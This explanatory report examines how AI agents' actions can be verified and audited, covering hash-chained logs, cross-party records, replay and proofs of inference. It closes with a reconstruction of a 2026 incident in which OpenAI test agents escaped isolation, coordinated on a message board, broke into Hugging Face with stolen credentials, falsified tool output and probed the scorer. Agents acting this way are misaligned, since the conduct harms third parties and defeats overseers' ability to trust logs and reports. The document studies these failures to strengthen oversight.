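The clearest measured progress by late 2026 came from outside ARIA. In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a program-verification company, published proofs about widely used open-source software. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Anthropic's model Claude turned existing tests into specifications, then proved that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

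The work also uncovered hundreds of errors. One of them, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, conditions that random tests would rarely reach. In *Black October*, Sundararajan quotes Anthropic as saying that some of the bugs had gone undetected through "trillions of test runs". These are the company's own figures, but they support the prediction that proofs would take much less work with AI.

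These proofs are weaker evidence about modelling the world. They concern programs for one type of processor, running one task at a time in a simulated Linux environment. People designed the processor and the operating system and specified how they should behave, which nobody has done for a patient. "Does not crash" is also an unusually simple specification. Clark Barrett, a co-author of both Reluplex and the 2024 paper, now runs a company that uses AI to verify software. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone still has to specify how each application should behave, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

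None of these results covers an agent that chooses its own tool calls in an open-ended environment. Two ARIA projects come closest. SAINT, led by Alessandro Abate at Oxford, aims at the "formal certification of AI agents in the world". ARIA's *Funded projects* listed it as active in September 2026, but as part of the programme's theoretical work. The other, one of the eight cybersecurity projects, concerns the containment of AI agents. In its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), under a separate programme, ARIA sought fundamental research to turn experimental evidence of agents' security into provable guarantees, so it still treated such guarantees as a research goal.

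Verified containment could still be valuable. A proof that an agent can reach the outside world only through a monitor would establish complete mediation, which most of the guarantees about tool calls have to assume. The hospital's agent could then order the painkiller only through the approved tool, but the proof would not show that the dose is right for the patient.

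## What a tamper-evident log proves and what it leaves open

Suppose the airline's agent cancels RES123, an uninsured economy ticket, 60 hours after the customer booked it, and the airline later has to explain how this happened. A proof about plans or tool calls cannot reconstruct a particular run. The airline needs a record, and anyone who relies on that record needs a reason to believe that nobody has changed it. Tamper-evident logs use well-understood cryptography to provide that reason. They do not establish that the entries were true when written or that every action has an entry.

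### A hash chain with five entries

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 hexadecimal digits. A small change to the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' calls from a separate machine, computes the hash of entry i as

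hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ i ∥ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the content of the entry and ∥ joins the parts together. With invented hashes of four digits, the log of the cancellation might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get-Resv, RES123: economy, no insurance | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | No-Flown, RES123: true | 7a1c | e05b |
| 3 | Hours-Diff: 60 | e05b | 31f8 |
| 4 | Cancel-Resv, RES123: cancelled | 31f8 | c9d2 |
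| 5 | Message to customer: trip cancelled | c9d2 | 58ae |

Now suppose someone at the airline changes 60 to 21 in entry 3, so that the cancellation appears to follow the 24-hour rule. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 3 gets, say, 9b40, but the log contains 31f8. If the person also changes the hash stored in entry 3 to 9b40, that entry looks correct, but entry 4 still lists 31f8 as the previous hash.

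The person can remove this mismatch too, by recomputing entries 4 and 5. The chain is then consistent again, but ends in, say, 2d77 instead of 58ae. Anyone who controls the entire log can do this in a moment. They can also delete entries 4 and 5 without breaking the chain, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out.

Someone outside the airline can detect the rewriting if they hold the hash 58ae and the number of entries. A digital signature on the latest hash also helps if whoever rewrites the log does not have the signing key. If the airline holds the key, it can sign the false chain too, but a customer who kept the earlier signature could then show that the airline had signed two different histories.

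*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes several places to record a hash, including timestamping services and public append-only logs. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) use a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral third party. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit.

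They tested their system on a synthetic log of 10,000 events by editing, deleting or swapping entries at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contains its hash. It also never revealed a fork, in which an operator keeps two valid histories and shows them to different people. When the system also published hashes on the blockchain, it detected every change and every fork. These results were predictable from the system's design, so they mainly confirm that the software works.

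Recording an event in the log took about 48 microseconds. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, publishing one hash per 100 events would cost about $2.30 for 100,000 events on a cheap network connected to Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of history would be unpublished at any time. An intruder who took over the machine could rewrite that unpublished history and record anything they liked from then on.

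### Proving that one entry is among a million

An auditor may need to check one cancellation without seeing other customers' bookings. A Merkle tree makes this possible. The software hashes the entries, then hashes these hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. For four entries with the hashes a, b, c and d,

root = H(H(a ∥ b) ∥ H(c ∥ d))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the airline gives the auditor the entry, the hash d, and H(a ∥ b). The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a ∥ b), and compares the outcome with the published root.

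Each additional level of the tree doubles the number of entries and adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that one entry is among a million. With SHA-256, they take up 640 bytes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key and put only hashes in the tree, so an operator can disclose three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. *aiAuthZ* erases the content of old entries after a set period but keeps their hashes, so the chain can still be verified. In both systems, an auditor can use a hash to check a surviving copy of a text, but not to recover a text that has been lost.

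A Merkle proof shows that an entry is in the log, but it can't show that another entry is absent. For example, an auditor who suspects that the agent skipped the flown check needs every entry for that run to establish that the log contains no such call before the cancellation.

### Unchanged entries can be false or incomplete

If the chain matches a hash held by an independent party, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries covered by that hash since the operator deposited it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a matching chain also means the record is true. They added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider and modified the software to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had not produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed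 the false entries after the software wrote them.

Omissions also happen without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, the software refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the refusal. Dai and colleagues found refused replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Numbering the entries would not reveal the gap, because the software numbers only the entries it writes.

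*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no analysis of an agent's own log can rule out actions missing from it. Suppose the log contains two emails, both sent with valid permission. These may be all the emails the agent sent, or the agent may also have sent a third without permission and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must return the same verdict. "Every email had permission" would be wrong in the second case, and "some email lacked permission" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is that the log cannot settle the question. Signatures do not help, because the missing email changes none of the signed entries.

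Refuting a claim about an agent is easier than supporting it. An auditor can refute the claim that an agent had permission for every email it sent by showing that one email lacked permission. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would reveal any other emails the agent sent.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for a tamper-evident log. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked readers whether each record was genuine. One language model detected 49 per cent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Another detected 85 per cent but also flagged 42 per cent of the originals. Human annotators, by majority vote of three, detected 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent.

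### The five dimensions of *Auditable Agents*

Protection against changes is one of five conditions that Nian and colleagues consider necessary for an audit. Each condition corresponds to a question the auditor has to answer.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Possible failure in the airline's log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The cancel call appears without its reservation number |
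| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | An earlier attempt that the monitor blocked is missing |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | No entry has a field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The entry names the tool but not who requested the action |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Staff can edit old entries |

Most of the dimensions have measures of both quantity and quality. For example, if a log contains every cancellation but only one of the five fields needed to reconstruct each, its action coverage is 100 per cent and its record fidelity is 20 per cent.

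The integrity scale has four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. It doesn't account for whether anyone outside the airline holds a copy of any hash. If no one does, the airline could rewrite the chain and re-sign it with its own key, and the log would still be rated at the highest level.

An approval rule illustrates Nian and colleagues' proposition that a policy is undecidable if the log lacks a field the policy needs. Suppose the airline requires a supervisor to approve every refund above $500 in advance. The log has 40,000 entries, each with a tool name, arguments, result and time, but no field for approvals. One entry shows an $800 refund at 15:02. If a supervisor approved it at 14:55, the agent complied, but if nobody had approved it by 15:02, the agent broke the rule. The log would be the same in both cases, and 40,000 more entries of the same type would not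 help. The airline could add an approval field to each refund or log approvals as separate events, but this would settle the question only for future refunds.

Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result. The proof is short because they define a policy as decidable only if the log contains every required field. This definition is too strict for policies with several conditions. If refunds need approval and must go to the original payment card, an entry with a different card reveals a violation even without an approval field. The auditor still needs evidence for every condition to establish compliance.

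Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a synthetic test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. Searching the policy-check field returned only the relevant entry.

### The evidence behind the framework

Nian and colleagues support their position with three sets of results, all from tools their own group built. The first comes from a scanner that analyses source code without running it. It reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent of cases, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

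These findings do not measure auditability. Nian and colleagues argue that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. The total may also include false positives, since only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence category. When a later version scanned the personal assistant OpenClaw, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives.

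The second result comes from *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), which describes a gateway of the same name that checks tool calls before they run. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, the gateway added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. This includes intercepting the call, sending it to the gateway and back, classifying it and applying the policies. The paper does not list signing and storing the record among these steps. Logging probably adds little, given the 48 microseconds that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, but a gateway on a distant server would add more delay. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the conclusion that such checks add relatively little delay is well supported.

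Implicit execution tracing lets an auditor estimate which agent wrote each passage of a joint text when there are no logs. It adds a faint statistical signal to each agent's choice of words as the agents write, which the auditor can later detect with secret keys. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent.

In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, the attribution score fell to between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time. The alternative methods scored only 0 to 4.2 per cent, well below chance, so the measure may be stricter than simple accuracy. The method works only if someone built in the signal beforehand, and it identifies the writer of a text, not whether an action complied with a policy. Nian and colleagues note that nothing can recover a required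 field that left no trace, and that signing an old record does not show it was unaltered before then.

### Three places to make the record

An auditor can learn more by comparing records from different parties than by better protecting a single record. Three parties can usually record a tool call.

| Writer | What it can record | What can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The software that runs the agent | Model outputs, tool calls, results, retries | Anything the software omits, by accident or design |
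| A gateway | Calls that pass through it, the policy version, the verdict | Calls that take another route |
| The receiving service | Every change to its own data, whatever route the call took | The agent's reasons, blocked attempts and, with a shared account, who acted |

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in each one, only the software running the agent wrote to the log. No framework kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting that software. The researchers reached these findings by having a language model read the source code, and a check with another company's model also found no such record.

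AEGIS adds a gateway by modifying the libraries that connect the agent to its model. A proposed tool call pauses until the gateway allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The gateway then signs a record of the call and adds it to a hash chain, so the log can include blocked attempts and human approvals as well as the calls that ran.

However, Yuan and colleagues assume that the modified libraries and the gateway are trustworthy, and they exclude calls that bypass the libraries. If the agent runs a script that contacts the booking service directly, the gateway can record the command that started the script but not the cancellation. AEGIS alone therefore does not guarantee complete mediation. In 84 of their runs, Dai and colleagues confined the agent to a network whose only exit led through a logging program, and no attempt to connect by another route succeeded.

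The receiving service's records can reveal actions that are missing from the other records. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which a firm's agent sends emails with attachments, and a policy requires a person to approve each recipient and attachment in advance. An authorization server records the approvals, and a mail gateway records what leaves the firm. The agent's signed log passes verification and contains three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account.

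The extra email has several possible explanations: the agent used a route that its log does not cover, an entry went missing from the log, or a person wrote the email from the agent's account. Zhao and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from the records whether the agent broke the policy. It might be possible to tell if the mail gateway also recorded which program sent each email.

Another email in the same case has a confirmation from the agent's chat window but no matching approval on the authorization server. The policy requires an approval from the server, so this email violates it if the server's log is complete. An approval field that the agent fills in itself is weak evidence of approval. Agent-C's proof had the same limitation, since it showed only that the agent had recorded a customer's "yes".

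Dai and colleagues automated the comparison of records. A separate program keeps its own ledger of everything that passes between the agent's software and the model, and of the processes the agent starts. Ledger items missing from the agent's record indicate omissions, and items that appear only in the agent's record indicate fabrications. The check found all 28 falsifications that the hash chain had missed. On 84 new runs, with all rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the unaltered records.

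They also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add sentences that the check would miss. Of 100 attempts, 35 succeeded, all by reusing a genuine sentence from the record. A stricter version of the check stopped this but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one agent.

A ledger of the model's messages can also record data that was falsified before it was logged. In one experiment, the software changed a failed test result to "passed" before it reached either the model or the agent's log, so the ledger contained the same false result. The separate record of processes revealed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed. If someone falsified the booking time before it reached the airline's agent, an auditor would likewise need the booking system's own record.

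The operator who runs the ledger can also rewrite it. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls and found that every one matched the ledger exactly. This match is stronger evidence than another signature by the operator, because the operator could not change the provider's copies. The tests covered only short coding tasks, so they do not show how well the method works for agents that run for days.

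### Replaying a decision

An investigator may also want to rerun the cancellation to see whether the model would repeat it, but even a complete list of tool calls is not enough for this.

One difficulty is the random choice of tokens. Storing the starting value of the random number generator, or always choosing the most likely token (a temperature of zero), removes this source of variation. But the model's calculations can still differ slightly between runs, because computers round numbers and the rounded result can depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. If two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model produces, and all later text may then differ.

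According to a 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Simon Willison, the order of these additions depends mainly on how many requests the server processes together. The same cancellation request could therefore get a different response when the server is busier.

Special software can make the calculations independent of the number of requests, but it runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines Lab's version. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the results still match only on the same type of graphics processor with the same software version.

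For an exact replay, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording the versions of the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the software that runs them, the numerical precision, the state of stored intermediate results, and how the server groups requests. An airline that uses a commercial model usually does not control most of these. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that providers also change the model's weights, its default instructions and the software around it. So a test six months later may examine a different system under the same name.

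The context may also be gone. The model's decision depended on the policy text, the tool descriptions, the whole conversation and all earlier tool results, and the booking database has changed since. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which model version and instructions were in use and who approved them. Such details are often spread across configuration files, test records and emails. The paper therefore proposes recording approvals and exceptions in the same audit trail as technical changes.

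A practical alternative is to rerun the agent's program with the recorded responses from the model and the tools, as *NovaFabric* (2026) can do. The rerun cannot show why the model proposed the cancellation, but it can test the ordinary software. If the monitor's rule allows cancellation only within 24 hours and the stored fact is 60 hours, the monitor should block the call every time. A recorded verdict of "allow" would mean that the monitor ran a different version of the rule, received a different fact, or did not work as intended.

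To study the model itself, an investigator can repeat the decision many times from the reconstructed context. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often the replayed action matches the original, without claiming exact reproduction. If the model cancelled in 7 of 100 attempts, this would show that the error can recur under those conditions, but it would not prove what caused the original error. The model's recorded chain of thought would not prove the cause either. If the model never cancelled in 100 attempts, this would not show that the log was false.

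### Proving which computation ran

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed a way to show that an organisation followed a fixed procedure, even if the procedure has to remain secret. Before deciding any cases, the organisation publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the procedure but prevents the organisation from changing it later. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed procedure produced the result without revealing the procedure or other people's data.

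Kroll and colleagues call the goal procedural regularity. An applicant can verify that the organisation applied the same procedure to everyone and settled on it before seeing the application. The proof does not show that the procedure is fair or that the data are correct.

For a language model, the committed procedure is the network with its weights, and a proof of inference shows that this network produced a given output from a given input. A customer could use such a proof to check that a provider had not substituted a cheaper model. Producing the proof is slow because it has to cover so many calculations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test of an established system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check.

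Newer systems are much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published results and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Two of the systems also report the time without a proof, and generating one makes them about 10 to 1,000 times slower.

*Sable* (2026) takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token to produce a proof for a model with 32 billion parameters, or roughly 0.02 seconds per token. If the time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, a proof for one step in which the airline's model reads 5,000 tokens would take about 80 to 120 seconds. That is too slow to do before each reply to a customer, but feasible for a disputed cancellation if the airline has kept the exact input. Sable does not yet hide the model's weights, which a commercial provider would want to keep secret.

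Checking only part of the computation is faster. The lightweight method commits to all intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals those along one path through the network, which the customer can check in 12 milliseconds. A single check may miss an error elsewhere in the network. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves that a sample of the computation was done correctly, and reports one test on a model with 70 billion parameters.

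Hardware attestation is another way to establish what software ran. A protected part of the processor measures the loaded software and signs the result, which an outsider can compare with the published version. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this for the gateway, though they have not built it. An auditor would then no longer have to trust the airline's assurance that logging was on, but would still have to trust the processor's signing key. The agent could also still bypass a genuine gateway if another route existed.

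Neither method shows that the decision was right. If the model received a booking time of 10 hours ago instead of the actual 60, a valid proof would still confirm that the correct model processed the false number.

Kroll and colleagues' approach could be useful for the airline's cancellation rule even without a proof about the model. The monitor applies only a few comparisons to a few facts, so a proof that it followed a committed version of the rule would be far smaller than a proof of the model's inference. A customer who was refused a cancellation 26 hours after booking could verify that the same limit applied to everyone. The customer and the airline would still have to agree on when the booking took place.

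## Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The records of the intrusion are unusually detailed and include about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, so investigators could study the agents' stated reasons as well as their actions. The two main accounts, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI.

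### The intrusion and its attribution

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can attack a program through a specified vulnerability. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret piece of data called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on isolated environments to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

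| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a message board on a shared internal server |
| 10 July | An agent finds credentials of Hugging Face users that were exposed online |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents on its own systems |
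| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face. They also gained administrator-level access to connected systems, copied credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face knew early on that the intrusion was, in its words, "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). Comparing the two companies' records linked the intrusion to OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server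 and the same outside account. Another attacker could have stolen the same credentials, but would probably not have used OpenAI's server and that account as well.

### Who held the records

| Record | Holder | What Wijk and colleagues could read | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board | OpenAI | All 1.2 million entries with the prefix that agents used for messages | Messages sent by other routes |
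| Transcripts with tool calls and chains of thought | OpenAI | About 1,300 | Lost passages, some falsified output, no times for individual actions |
| Other data from OpenAI's infrastructure | OpenAI | Data that OpenAI supplied on request | No direct access |
| Agents' logs from an outside code sandbox | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's published timeline | Actions that Hugging Face could not recover |

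*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes from that timeline. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. It describes them as the work of "the agent". Only OpenAI's records showed that hundreds of agents took part.

OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine of its researchers and accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others.

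Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced their drafting and editing, though they stand by their claims. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI's terms as too restrictive and called for the access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

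### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

At first, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts where agents had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of these. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25 per cent. Most of the attack was therefore missing from the transcripts, and the missing part might have differed from the part they had.

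Wijk and colleagues reported this gap in a draft on 7 August. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected every ExploitGym transcript of the two models involved from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location and message prefix. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that produced 93, identified the likely author of six more, and could not trace one. With 99 of the 100 attributed, the agents in the collection wrote at least about 95 per cent of the messages, at 95 per cent confidence.

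This test would miss any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because both the selection rule and the sample start from the board. A full comparison of the transcripts with Hugging Face's 17,600 actions could reveal such agents.

Many transcripts are also incomplete. Some lost their latest part when the agent's environment reset, and others end too early. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

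The times of individual actions had to be reconstructed from moments when an agent had read a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The test also gives more weight to periods with many clock readings. The order of the main events is reliable, but the order of two actions a minute apart may not be.

### What the three main numbers count

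Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Each number comes from a different procedure.

The number of agents apparently comes from the 1,196 selected transcripts. It may include agents that read the board without writing anything.

There were far fewer messages than the 1.2 million entries because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. The investigators used text patterns to sort the entries and reassemble the files, and found about 6,000 files. They put the other messages at about 63,000 in the text, but the categories in their table add up to about 70,700. This leaves the total uncertain by several thousand, which barely affects the conclusion that the agents communicated on a large scale.

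The figure of 700 attackers depends most on judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts and marked any attack on Hugging Face or activity that clearly served one, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials, so the 700 agents did not necessarily all enter Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues checked some of the model's work by hand but give no error rate for this count.

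GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face used another developer's model, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, for its own analysis.

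### Transcripts with false output

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contain tool output that an agent falsified. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agents wrote that they wanted to appear to have obtained the flag in the permitted way.

All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They saw no sign that an agent had changed earlier parts of a transcript. But their search missed some falsifications they knew about from other evidence, and they could not rule out subtler ones. As with the coding agents that Dai and colleagues tested, a hash chain would not have revealed the false output.

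OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This fits the outside findings only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received, or if OpenAI's reviewers did not observe these 96 cases.

### Actions and coordination

The account of what the agents did has the strongest support because it draws on records from two companies with different interests. Falsified output in one agent's transcript could not have produced the matching traces at Hugging Face. Some details still conflict. For example, OpenAI counts 14 working credentials in the 10 July discovery, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

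The evidence of coordination is almost as strong. It comes almost entirely from OpenAI's systems, but the investigators could often trace a message from the transcript of the agent that wrote it, through the board, to the transcript of an agent that acted on it. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from this agent, directly or through others.

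The timing is also evidence that the agents coordinated. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another reproduced the result and posted it on the board. The share of established board users taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Hundreds of agents are unlikely to have turned to the same target independently within hours.

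It is less clear how much the coordination helped. Wijk and colleagues say that some experiments would have been impossible for a single agent. In one type of experiment, an agent near the end of its budget submitted its work and left behind a program that reported to the board on how the scoring ran. But the agents never found a general way to cheat the scoring during the period studied, and the investigators could not tell how much of the joint work was a distraction.

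### Responsibility

The transcripts show that about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. They contain little about the people who could have prevented the attack. The main source on those people is OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI reports that it had several warnings. In May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared server as another message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day.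 The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This admission is against OpenAI's interest, so it is credible evidence that the warnings existed. It is weaker evidence of who knew what, because the independent investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. Wijk and colleagues also did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

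Even a complete record would not settle how to divide blame among those who designed the test environment, those who let the run continue and those who trained the model, because that also depends on each group's duties.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents' motive is the least certain part of the reconstruction. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Hugging Face likewise believes they wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

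One reason for this conclusion is that the agents already had a way to obtain the answers. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and confirmed the method on a real target. Many also wrote that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way, which they had inferred from the paper that introduced ExploitGym. But OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

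The agents' behaviour fits what they wrote. If they had expected the flag to be enough, they would have had little reason to spend days on ways to disguise how they had obtained it. This explains why they kept working after they had the answers, but it does not fully explain why they chose Hugging Face. The files they took there fit both readings. For example, a private archive from a similar benchmark could contain both solutions and clues about scoring.

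The other main evidence is a classification of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. A language model tagged every motive each agent expressed.

| Motive expressed in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or transcripts of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
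| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the first two motives, so the conclusion about the main motive depends on how the model ranked them. It ranked information about the scorer first for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or transcripts first for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to check the classifications carefully and that these two motives were often hard to separate.

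The sample also comes from a single hour, when the attack was already popular, so the agents that started it may have had other reasons. The search for credentials began when the board's founder wanted access to a dataset with another model's attempts at a similar test. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that hidden logs might contain new approaches and that it could "help broader ecosystem".

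Other explanations concern the agents' general tendencies. One of the investigators gave a personal view in an article on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader suggested in a comment that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task. This is compatible with an interest in the scorer, since understanding the scorer was a way to pass.

OpenAI found a possible cause in training. In one training task, an agent gained access to the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that cheating and unauthorised probing of systems had increased over the training runs behind the research model. Such rewards could have made an attack more likely, whatever reasons the agents gave. The outside investigators were not asked to study training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*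 reports that METR thinks a full investigation should cover training and could take weeks or months.

The best-supported part of the explanation is that impossible tasks contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI used 898 ExploitGym tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. If this percentage counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. This comparison does not depend on the agents' stated reasons. But agents also worked longer on hard tasks, which gave them more time to find the board.

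### Chain of thought as evidence of reasons

Most of the evidence about motive comes from the agents' chains of thought. A chain of thought is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the action. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour, which is possible even when it isn't entirely faithful. For example, if an agent writes "I will use these stolen credentials to learn about the scorer", a reader can detect the break-in even if the real cause of the agent's action was a habit from training.

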